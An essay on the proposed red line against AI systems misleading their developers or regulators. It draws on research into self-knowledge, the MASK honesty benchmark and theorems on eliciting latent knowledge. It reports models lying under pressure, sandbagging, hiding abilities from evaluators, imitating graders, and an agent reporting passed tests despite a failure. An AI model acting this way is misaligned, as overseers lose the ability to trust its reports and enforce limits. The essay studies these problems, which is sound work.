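# Honest but wrong: AI self-reports and the proposed ban on deceiving regulators

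## What does a ban on AI deceiving regulators assume about self-knowledge?

An AI red line is a limit on how an AI system may behave or be used that applies whatever the benefit of crossing it. Scientists and campaigners have proposed many in recent years. Most are easy to picture, such as bans on a system copying itself without permission or helping anyone build a biological weapon. One early list also includes a different kind of limit, under which no AI system should be able to mislead the people who build or regulate it about what it can do and is likely to do.

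Overseers can learn about an AI system by testing it, watching how people use it, looking inside it or asking it about itself. Language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, readily answer questions about themselves, but their answers are often wrong. A model can therefore misinform a regulator without intending to. Whether a ban on misleading regulators is workable despite this depends first on what the ban requires.

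### The Beijing clause

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, divides red lines into two kinds. Some restrict how people use AI. For example, a city may not use it for mass surveillance, even if the software is capable of it. Others restrict how the system behaves and so constrain its design. For example, it must refuse to help with a bioweapon even when a user orders it to. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a piece by members of its council on the future of AI, adds that governments would typically enforce limits on use by punishing violations afterwards, while limits on behaviour may also require checks before release. It also argues that a good red line forbids something measurable and obviously unacceptable, and applies everywhere.

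A ban on misleading regulators is a limit on behaviour, and some prominent lists of such limits omit it. In September 2025 campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on a set of limits by the end of 2026. Its examples and those in the World Economic Forum piece include systems that pose as human, but neither set mentions systems that mislead regulators.

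The proposed ban appears in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statement came out of a two-day meeting in Beijing in March 2024, attended by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, among others. The first four of its five red lines concern systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, gain undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. The fifth, under the heading "Deception", rules out any system able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand its likelihood or capability" of crossing the other four.

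The sentence setting out the ban does not mention intent. Its verb is "cause", and a thermometer that reads two degrees low causes its owner to misunderstand the temperature. The heading does suggest intent, since in ordinary speech a deceiver means to deceive. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, shortens the clause to a ban on systems that "deceive their creators". A reader who knows only this version would take the clause for a ban on lying, but the full version also covers systems that mislead without intent.

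Because the clause says "able", it limits what a system could do to its overseers' beliefs, so a system might breach it before misleading anyone. "Consistently" means that an occasional slip would not breach it. "Misunderstand" covers errors in either direction, so a system that makes itself look more dangerous than it is causes a misunderstanding too. The clause also covers more than speech. A system that does badly on purpose in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, misleads the tester without making any statement.

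### Why the other limits depend on it

A regulator who wants to enforce a limit on cyberattacks must find out whether a system can launch them and whether it is likely to. A system that leads inspectors to the wrong answer can pass every check and then break the limit after release. In *Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers*, Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that deception of developers deserves priority over other AI risks because it undermines the search for all of them. They describe two ways the damage spreads. Regulators and users depend heavily on what developers disclose, so a developer with false beliefs passes them on. Companies also use current AI systems to design and evaluate the next ones, so an error about one model can carry over to its successors.

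Other bodies also take AI deception seriously. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the deception of evaluators as a case study of a risk that society should not accept, and the United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on AI Deception* warns that deception can lead to humans losing control of AI systems.

The core of this reasoning does not depend on motive. An inspector who wrongly believes that a system cannot attack a power grid will approve it, whether the system lied or was mistaken. Duan and colleagues accept that strategic and non-strategic deception can both leave developers acting on false beliefs, but they rank strategic deception as worse because a system with a goal may adapt to escape detection. A system that is merely wrong about itself does not work against the tester, so better tests should expose the error.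 This is a good reason to treat lies more severely than mistakes, but the Beijing clause does not distinguish between them.

### What a system can do and what it would do

The clause covers both a system's "capability" and its "likelihood" of crossing a line, which are different kinds of fact. A capability is what a system can do when it is properly prompted, given suitable tools and tested. A disposition, which much of the research literature calls a propensity, is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

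A regulator would need to ask about both an AI system's capabilities and its dispositions. A question about capability might be whether the system can break into a hospital's network without human help. A question about disposition might be whether the system would stop if an operator ordered it to in the middle of a task, or would first copy itself somewhere else. One successful break-in would settle the first question, but no single trial would settle the second, because a system that stops ninety-nine times may not stop the hundredth time, or may stop only when it detects a test.

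Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference as a pair of formulas. For a capability, the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's level of skill, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds change, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More skill always helps. With a disposition, too little and too much can both cause failure, so the formula multiplies two such curves:

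P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. The full version also makes the curves steeper when the range is narrow. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the third and an overcautious one takes the first, so both earn less on average than the second option pays, even though both can do the sum.

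A system's report that it is careful means little until someone specifies the situation, because the same degree of caution suits one task and spoils another. But a disposition can still be stable enough for a statement about it to be right or wrong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues steered language models towards more or less of four tendencies, estimated the strength of each on one set of questions, and could then predict the models' behaviour on different tasks. Those tendencies were mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, and a disposition to resist shutdown may be much harder to measure.

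### Honest reports and accurate reports

A self-report is a statement an AI system makes about itself, for example about its abilities, likely behaviour or internal states. It is honest if it matches what the system holds to be true, and accurate if it matches the facts. What a system "holds to be true" is whatever information guides the rest of its output, such as the plans it makes when nobody is asking about its abilities. This information need not be a conscious belief.

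Suppose an inspector asks a model whether it can break into a certain kind of server without help, and the model answers no. There are four possibilities, because the answer can be honest or dishonest and, in either case, true or false.

| | Accurate | Not accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The model holds that it cannot break in. In thorough tests it fails every time. | The model holds that it cannot break in. With better tools it succeeds. This is an honest mistake. |
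| Not honest | The model holds that it can break in, and answers no to avoid restrictions. It has overrated itself, and in thorough tests it fails every time. | The model holds that it can break in, and answers no to avoid restrictions. It can. |

The inspector receives the same "no" in every cell. Tests can distinguish the left column from the right, at least for capabilities. Distinguishing the top row from the bottom requires separate evidence about what the model believes, which is harder to get.

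Definitions of deception cover different parts of the table. The survey *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) describes it as the systematic production of false beliefs as a means to some goal other than the truth. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (Chen et al., 2025), requires that the false beliefs secure an outcome that benefits the system. Both definitions fit the bottom right cell and exclude honest mistakes. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the European Union's code for developers of general-purpose AI, defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. It gives evading oversight as an example but does not require a goal, so a persistent honest mistake could qualify. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) goes furthest, because its catalogue of deceptive behaviour expressly includes outputs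 that mislead because the system has learned an inaccurate picture of the world. The Beijing clause is closer to the last two, since it condemns both cells of the right-hand column as long as the error is consistent.

### The argument from missing self-knowledge

The difficulty for the ban fits into four steps.

1. Where overseers rely on a system's own word, a ban on misleading them requires the system to make true statements about itself.
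2. A speaker can reliably make true statements about a matter only if it knows the facts.
3. Language models often do not know the relevant facts about themselves.
4. So a model with entirely honest intentions can still break the ban.

The first step holds only if the assessment relies on what the system says about itself, and much of the argument depends on that condition. An inspector who never asks the system anything can't be misled by its answers directly. But self-reports can still enter an assessment indirectly, for instance when an agent summarises its own work for the developer and the developer passes the summary on.

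One objection to the second step is that a system can avoid misleading anyone by admitting when it does not know the answer. That is correct, but the system then has to recognise which facts about itself it lacks. The developer could instead supply the facts, by training the model on its own test results or putting them in its instructions. The model's statements might then be accurate, but they would repeat evidence that the regulator could read directly, and they would go out of date as soon as someone gave the model a new tool.

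As for the third step, every model in the single-step tests of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) overestimated its own success rate. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models that forecast their success on command-line tasks overshot by 13 to 41 percentage points. Because these errors all lean the same way, the word "consistently" in the Beijing clause does not exclude them. Most models in the first study were still better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they could not. Neither experiment covered dangerous abilities or dispositions. Overestimates of this kind would lead a regulator to fear a system's hacking skills too much, which is less alarming than fearing them too little, but the clause as written forbids both errors.

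The European *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists a model's ability to reason about itself, and to know when someone is evaluating it, as possible sources of systemic risk. A model needs some of that ability to give a regulator accurate answers about itself, but the same ability would help a model with bad aims to recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A developer who improves a model's self-knowledge to comply with a ban on misleading regulators may therefore also make deliberate deception easier.

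One could conclude from this argument that the ban is unworkable. Systems must be able to stay behind a red line, and developers must be able to prove that they will. The essay on the OECD's site concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot prove this for red lines in general. The ban on deceiving regulators has a further problem. A regulator who applied the Beijing wording literally would have to condemn any model that is regularly wrong about itself in a way that bears on the other four lines, even if the model is well-meaning. But if regulators excused honest mistakes, any lying system could use that defence, because a false "no" looks the same whether the system is lying or mistaken.

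The other conclusion is that the ban is weaker than it looks but still worth having. The Beijing statement places the burden of proof on developers, who must meet it with tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, and it does not tell regulators to rely on a model's word. The European code likewise requires evaluations that minimise the risk of deception by the model, and it provides for evaluators to see the model's internal activity and written reasoning where appropriate. On this view, poor self-knowledge makes only one source of evidence unreliable. How much that matters depends on the question. Testers can check directly whether a model can exploit a known software flaw, so they don't need to ask it. They have far less evidence about what a system would do in a situation they cannot stage, such as a real chance to escape its operators' control, and there the model's own account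 may be hard to replace.

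## How can an honest mistake be told apart from a lie?

A test may show that a model's answer is false, but showing that the model lied also requires evidence of what it believed. Someone who gives a stranger wrong directions has lied only if they believed the directions were wrong. We infer people's beliefs from their motives and from what they did or wrote elsewhere, but researchers disagree about what would count as a belief in a language model.

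### What a language model could believe

Some philosophers hold that a system believes something only if it contains an internal structure that represents it, such as a sentence in an inner code. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) instead follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in judging belief by behaviour. On this view, a system has a belief, whether or not it is conscious, to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts what it does. Programmers often reason this way when a coding assistant keeps issuing commands for the wrong package manager. They conclude that it "thinks" the project uses that one, correct the prompt, and usually get the right result.

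Telling an honest mistake from a lie requires some idea of what the system wants. Beliefs and desires together produce actions, so an observer who knows two of the three can work out the other. This works quite well for animals. We can usually assume that a dog wants food, so if it ignores a cupboard, it probably doesn't believe there is food inside. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that nobody can list a language model's desires with the same confidence. A model that denies it can break into a server may believe the denial and want to be helpful, or it may believe it can break in and want to avoid restrictions.

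People often reveal a lie when their actions contradict their words. A chatbot that only converses has no separate actions to check, so if it asserts one thing today and the opposite tomorrow, there is no more reason to treat one statement as its real view than the other. Models that run code and use tools take actions that can be compared with what they say.

Some false statements may also have no belief behind them. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animal deception. The stick insect is at the bottom, because its body misleads predators whatever it does. A dog that whines at the door because whining has led to the garden before is higher up, and a poker player who bluffs to change an opponent's mind is at the top. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and models sometimes deny abilities that they plainly show in other settings. Whether they are aware of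 this is an open question. If the denial is a trained reflex, like the dog's whining, it isn't a lie, but it isn't clearly an honest mistake either, because the model may never have assessed its ability.

### The MASK benchmark

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, avoids most of this debate by using working definitions of belief and lying. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to a factual question when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from that belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true.

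The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a statement known to be true or false, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%." It runs in four steps.

1. The testers ask the model about the statement three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions to check that the model's other answers fit. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
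2. They give the model a prompt, written by a person, in which the truth is inconvenient. It might have to draft a press statement or a grant proposal that would read better with a falsehood in it.
3. A second language model reads all the replies and extracts the position each one takes on the statement.
4. A program compares the position under pressure with the belief, which gives honesty, and the belief with the known answer, which gives accuracy.

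A model lies if it tells a neutral questioner that the San Diego Zoo has no living mammoths and then advertises them in a brochure. If the model believes the zoo has them, the same brochure is inaccurate but honest, and the benchmark does not count it as a lie.

In early 2025 the results were poor. No model was openly honest in even half of the examples. The scores of five models show how much depends on the way one counts:

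| Model | Lied | Honest | Evaded or had no stable belief | Accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.5% | 27.5% | 51.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Ren and colleagues compared these scores with the computing power used in training. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), with honesty scored as the share of examples without a lie. Part of the drop in honesty comes from the scoring. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B lied least of the five, but mainly because it seldom gave a clear answer that contradicted a stable belief. When the researchers left out examples where a model had no belief, the drop was smaller but remained.

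They also checked whether GPT-4o's own replies agreed with their label of "lie". After the model had answered under pressure, they asked it, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or clearly dishonest.

Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the best score is about 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95%. These scores also count evasions and missing beliefs as successes, and such cases make up between a quarter and a third of most models' responses. The improvement is also uneven. Of the seven newer models tested in the blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, most still followed the old trend, in which larger models are less honest, but two were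 among the most accurate and far more honest than the trend predicts.

A high score also does not show that a model is unable to deceive. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), researchers ran MASK on twelve models that also played a social game in which one player is a secret impostor. They expected the more honest models to be worse impostors, but GPT-5 scored high on honesty and still won an average share of its games. MASK measures how often a model lies under pressure, whereas the Beijing clause forbids a system that is "able" to mislead.

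Some developers already use the benchmark in safety decisions. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI set a limit of 50% dishonesty on it, and a week later announced a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the result raised no serious concern because people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant.

"Lie" may be too strong a word, because MASK does not check for intent. Its designers tried to build intent into the scenarios by choosing situations where a false statement would plausibly mislead someone. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a language model, uses the same test but records a response "inconsistent with knowledge" where MASK records a lie. Smith and colleagues give an example that supports this caution. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who must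 tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance but added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. It seems to have been writing fiction, where a character's lie is not a lie to the reader. Most of the models that Smith and colleagues asked found MASK's prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users.

### When the question is about the model itself

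MASK covers only statements with a verifiable answer. A regulator would want to use it on statements such as "this model can break into a hospital's network without help", which can't be verified until someone runs a thorough test. The model's accuracy can't be scored before then, but it seems its honesty can, because the honesty score compares two things the model says.

A model has no obvious reason to mislead when asked a neutral question about the poverty rate, so its answer is good evidence of what it believes. But a question about its hacking skills has consequences for the model even when worded neutrally. A model that is trying to hide an ability will deny it in response to the neutral prompt as well as under pressure. The two answers will match, and the benchmark will score the model as honest.

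Prompts can also easily change a model's beliefs about itself. Smith and colleagues instructed Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. It kept saying so under ordinary questioning, and only strong contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak made it stop. The claim was less persistent when the instructions told Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed what the model believed, so "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude prompts that might change a model's beliefs. Excluding them is nearly impossible for questions about abilities, because a model often learns which tools it has from the same instructions. If a company's instructions wrongly say that the model has no internet access, the model may repeat this to an inspector in good faith.

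### The referee and the linesman

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the distinction mathematically. They describe the world with causal influence diagrams, where arrows between variables run from cause to effect. Some variables are random, some are an agent's decisions, and one records the agent's score. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent sees that variable before it decides. The variables it does not see are latent, and it has to guess their values.

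The account uses two diagrams, one for how the world really works and one for how the agent takes it to work. When someone asks about a variable Y, an answer y is truthful, which here means accurate, if Y really has the value y. It is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o),

where o is everything the agent observes and Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own diagram. In other words, an honest answer is the agent's best guess. Any agent can be honest in this sense, while no agent can be truthful about everything. The definition covers plain answers without a stated confidence, so a model that is 51% sure it cannot do something and one that is 99% sure both answer honestly with the same "no".

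Their example is a football referee who must decide whether a player is offside. He relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. Once, they wrongly report offside and he repeats the call. The call is honest but wrong, and nobody with the same information could have done better. A second referee falsely believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. They are always right, and correctly report that a goal is onside, but he rules it out because he doesn't trust them. His call is also honest but wrong. He had all the information he needed, and the error came from his false belief about the linesmen.

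Both cases carry over to a model that reports on its own abilities. Let Y be whether the model can break into a certain kind of server on its own, and let the linesmen be the developer's testers, whose findings appear in the model's instructions. A trusting model reads that it failed the test and tells the regulator that it can't break in. But the testers had given it poor tools, and it would succeed with better ones. A suspicious model reads, correctly, that it passed. It learned from older text that language models cannot do such things, so it discounts the result and also says no. Both answers are honest but false. Better testing would correct the trusting model but not the suspicious one, which already had accurate results and ignored them.

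Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent's honest answers are always true. The agent's observations must be enough to determine the answer, and the agent must be capable enough to perform almost optimally however its environment shifts. A self-report about a dangerous ability will rarely meet the first condition, since test results seldom rule out that the model would succeed with a better tool or prompt. The proof also assumes that the agent's answer affects its score directly, without changing the world first. If a regulator restricts a model because of its answer, the answer has changed the world, and this may well affect the model's score.

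### Why correct feedback cannot guarantee honesty

If a perfect video review checked every call and rewarded the referee for the correct ones, his best strategy would be to give his honest best guess each time. Training a model on verified answers might produce honesty in the same way if the graders were never wrong, but human graders make mistakes. The main result of Friedl and colleagues concerns the effects of those mistakes.

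They compare two agents. An honest agent gives the answer it thinks most likely to be true. An "evaluation simulator" gives the answer it thinks the grader will accept. The impossibility theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Training rewards an answer when it matches the grader's best guess.
- The grader makes no mistakes in the training situations, but would make one in at least one other situation.
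- The training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, so it may produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

In the proof, the grader's guess is always the true answer during training, so the honest agent and the simulator give the same answers and the marks cannot favour either. When the grader errs, the honest agent still gives the answer most likely to be true, while the simulator gives the grader's wrong one. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's opinion instead of whether the code is correct, and the difference appears only when the code contains a flaw too subtle for the engineer to see.

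The result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It shows that training might go wrong, but gives no estimate of how likely this is. If some feature of training made honest agents more likely than simulators, the assumption of indifference would fail and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also covers only training that judges an agent by its behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that look inside the model. The definitions also assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, which may not hold for a very advanced system.

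A companion theorem, which also assumes that an answer affects only the score, shows that if the graders make mistakes during training and the model can learn their pattern, then every agent that performs optimally simulates the graders. Random mistakes need not have this effect. But if the graders all believe that language models cannot do a certain kind of hacking, and mark any claim to the contrary as false, the best-scoring model will deny the ability even if its own best guess is that it has it.

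This makes a regulator's task harder, because an evaluation simulator's false answers are the ones its graders would have believed. When the truth comes out, the model's denial will look like an honest mistake that everyone made.

### When nobody can see the belief

In April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), defines dishonesty as stating something the model "believes" to be false, and incompetence as stating something false that it takes to be true. According to the document, researchers can sometimes find out what a model takes to be true by studying its internal workings. When they have no insight into what, if anything, it takes to be true, the document calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined", meaning that no procedure exists for applying it.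 There may still be a difference between lying and being mistaken in these cases, but a regulator would have to guess which had occurred.

*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software engineers look for "honesty bugs", cases where a model that has to report faithfully makes an explicit claim that conflicts with its own judgment at that moment. In the paper's example, an AI agent runs a set of software tests and one fails. The agent notes the failure in its written reasoning but reports that all the tests passed. The log proves the report false, and the reasoning is evidence that the agent was dishonest. If the reasoning is missing, Xiao and colleagues still call the report incorrect, but their verdict on honesty is "inconclusive".

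The timing matters because an agent's judgment can change during a task. The software around a model controls which earlier results the model can still see, and if it drops the failed test, the model may sincerely report success. Asking the model afterwards helps little, since its answer may reflect a revised judgment. Written reasoning is better evidence, but it is sometimes incomplete, and many commercial services show only a summary or nothing. Xiao and colleagues cite a case in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload data to an outside address although its reasoning described replying without using any tools. A regulator who adopted their approach would need the original reasoning, and even then would often have to return a finding of "inconclusive".

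### Is consistency enough?

One reply is that the puzzle about belief is exaggerated. If a model gives the same answer however and wherever it is asked, that answer is its belief for every practical purpose, and a statement that departs from it is a lie. MASK relies on this idea, which has some support. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, as one would expect if they hold firmer beliefs. Smith and colleagues accept that asking a question repeatedly in different words is often enough to find out what a model believes in a given context.

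They also point out that a model keeping up a lie will answer consistently. The method therefore works best when the model has no reason to mislead, and worst in the cases a ban on deception is meant to cover. A model that developers have trained to deny a certain skill would also pass, because it will deny the skill in any wording, whether or not it has ever assessed that skill.

Inconsistent answers are also hard to interpret. Gemini gave different answers about its identity depending on its instructions, and on Smith and colleagues' account it was probably sincere each time. A regulator who treated every contradiction as a lie would punish models for believing what their operators told them.

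*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) similarly argues that coherence cannot single out the internal pattern that represents what a model believes, because many patterns will approximately satisfy the rules of logic and probability. It adds three tests: whether the pattern is accurate, whether it works the same way across subjects, and whether the model uses it. The accuracy test is hard to apply to a model's beliefs about itself, because it requires known answers.

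The test of use is more promising, and it can also work from the outside. Suppose a model tells an inspector that it can't break into a server. The inspector could then give it a job that requires access to one, and let it either do the work itself or pay a specialist from a limited budget. If it tries to break in itself, it has acted against its own report, which is much stronger evidence of a lie than another conversation would be. If it hires the specialist, the inspector learns less, because the model may believe it would fail or may not want to show that it can succeed.

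## Do language models know what they can do?

A model that hires the specialist may sincerely but wrongly expect to fail at the job. Researchers can check expectations like this more easily than most things a model says about itself. They ask the model how likely it is to succeed at a task, have it try, and compare the forecast with the result. Most of these experiments have found that models expect to succeed far more often than they do, but the newest frontier models seem to underrate their general level of ability.

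### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and solves six. Before each attempt it states the probability that it will succeed. Its calibration is good if the stated probabilities match the results, so that it solves about 60% of the tasks to which it gave 60%. Its discrimination is good if it gives higher probabilities to the six tasks it will solve than to the four it will fail. Three imaginary models show how far these can come apart:

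| Model | Forecasts | Average forecast | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for every task | 60% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 95% for the six it solves, 85% for the four it fails | 91% | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| C | 80% for five tasks, of which it solves four; 40% for the other five, of which it solves two | 60% | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless to an inspector who wants to know which six tasks it can do. Model B's forecasts perfectly separate the tasks it can do from those it can't, but B is overconfident, with an average forecast 31 percentage points above its success rate. An inspector who had seen B's past results could learn that it fails the tasks it gives an 85% chance of success, while A's past results would not help in this way.

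AUROC measures discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one solved and one failed task in which the solved task had the higher forecast, with ties counted as half. Model C has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The solved task has the higher forecast in 12 and is tied in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and forecasting 50% every time gives a score of exactly 0.25.

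Real models can behave like A. In one test in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small model worked through simulated household tasks with the randomness in its output switched off. Before starting, it gave every task a success probability of exactly 0.50.

### Forecasts on 1,140 coding tasks

Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut ran three forecasting experiments for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025). The first used 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They showed each model a task, told it not to solve it yet, warned that a later failure would be a very costly mistake, and asked for its chance of success. Separately, they had the model write the code and checked whether it worked. They switched off hidden reasoning, the text many recent models generate before answering, because a model could otherwise solve the problem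 before giving its forecast.

The Llama, GPT and Claude models all showed the overconfidence mentioned earlier, though most discriminated better than chance. The Claude family was the only one whose newer and larger models knew themselves better. Its more capable models were less overconfident, and their discrimination seemed to be improving too. But Claude's discrimination was poor to begin with, and most of its models still discriminated worse than several Llama and GPT models.

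A model can beat chance on this test without any information about its own abilities. Some tasks are hard for any programmer, and a model that recognises them will forecast a lower chance of success on tasks it is likely to fail. An outside observer who read the same tasks could do that too.

### The contract game

The second experiment gave the models a reason to forecast carefully. Each model played a software contractor who received nine offers in a row. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct submission earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded and then saw the next offer.

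If p is the chance of success, accepting a contract is worth on average

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1),

so a player who cares only about average profit should accept whenever p is above 50%. Barkan and colleagues arranged for half of all offers to be solvable. They took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and built one trial for each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable offers. (They adjusted the set slightly for two models that came out later.) A model that accepted everything would break even on average. One that knew its limits perfectly would accept half the offers and earn an average of $4.50 per trial.

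GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions after failing, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. It got no better at telling which tasks it could do, but it had some ability to rank them from the start, and it learned from its failures to turn down more of the tasks it ranked low. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, mainly by accepting fewer offers. Yet every model's average forecast stayed above 50% to the end, even though Barkan and colleagues had told the models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

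The game also provides some evidence about honesty, because a model that exaggerated its forecasts might not act on them. Barkan and colleagues looked for a cut-off in each model's forecasts, above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them. The cut-offs accounted for nearly all the decisions, which were roughly those of a cautious player who believed the forecasts. So the models seem to have acted on the inflated forecasts they reported, which makes the errors look like honest mistakes. The evidence is not conclusive, because each model gave its forecast and its decision in the same line of text and may have made the decision fit the forecast.

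### Does confidence improve during a long task?

The third experiment tested whether models learn, as they work on a task, if they can complete it. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of software bugs that a model has to fix by editing a project's code. Each model could issue up to 70 commands per problem, and after every command it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

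Most models' forecasts did not improve as they worked on a problem, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on the problems they would solve, which at first improved their discrimination. Then their confidence gradually rose on the problems they would fail too, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. Most OpenAI models did get better at discriminating as they worked. This experiment allowed hidden reasoning, but models with it were no better than models without it.

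An experiment on later models found confidence moving the other way. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 harder software problems and used separate copies of the same models to estimate the chance of success. Some copies saw only the problem, some watched part of the attempt, and some reviewed the finished code. Their average estimates were:

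| Model | Before the attempt | A quarter of the way | Three quarters of the way | After the attempt | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell during the work in all three models, and Opus 4.5 ended up slightly too pessimistic. But the drop was almost useless for predicting success, because it was about as large on attempts that would succeed as on those that would fail. Copies of the models that saw only the finished code were confident again. They may have assumed that plausible-looking code worked.

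The wording of the question also matters. When Kaddour and colleagues asked the reviewing copies to hunt for bugs before giving an estimate, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points. One copy, asked to review a fix, gave it an 85% chance of succeeding, while another, asked to find faults in the same fix, gave it 25%. The fix failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new wording lowered all the estimates by about the same amount and did not help separate good code from bad. Rescaling the model's original estimates to fit the known results corrected its calibration much better, but this method requires already having the results, and it leaves discrimination as weak as before.

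### Small and large models at the command line

*Blind Spots*, the October 2026 study cited earlier, compared how well small and large models predict their own success. It tested two models small enough to run on a consumer device and GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models whose weights anyone can download. The tasks, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository, came from two benchmarks of command-line work. Before attempting a task, each model read it and gave five estimates of its chance of success, which the researchers averaged. They then measured the model's success rate on the task over as many as 32 attempts.

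| Model | Overconfidence on the easier benchmark | Overconfidence on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell further. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, while the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40 (lower is better). Forecasting 50% for every task would have scored 0.25, better than either small model.

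On one task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 also forecast 88% and succeeded 26 times. These forecasts seem to have depended on how the task looked, not on which model was attempting it. But on another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times, so the forecasts did sometimes reflect real differences in skill.

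Models' assessments of their finished work were not always reliable either. Qwen3.5-9B marked 31 of its 32 attempts at the second task as successful. A regulator could not make up for a poor forecast by asking such a model how the task had gone.

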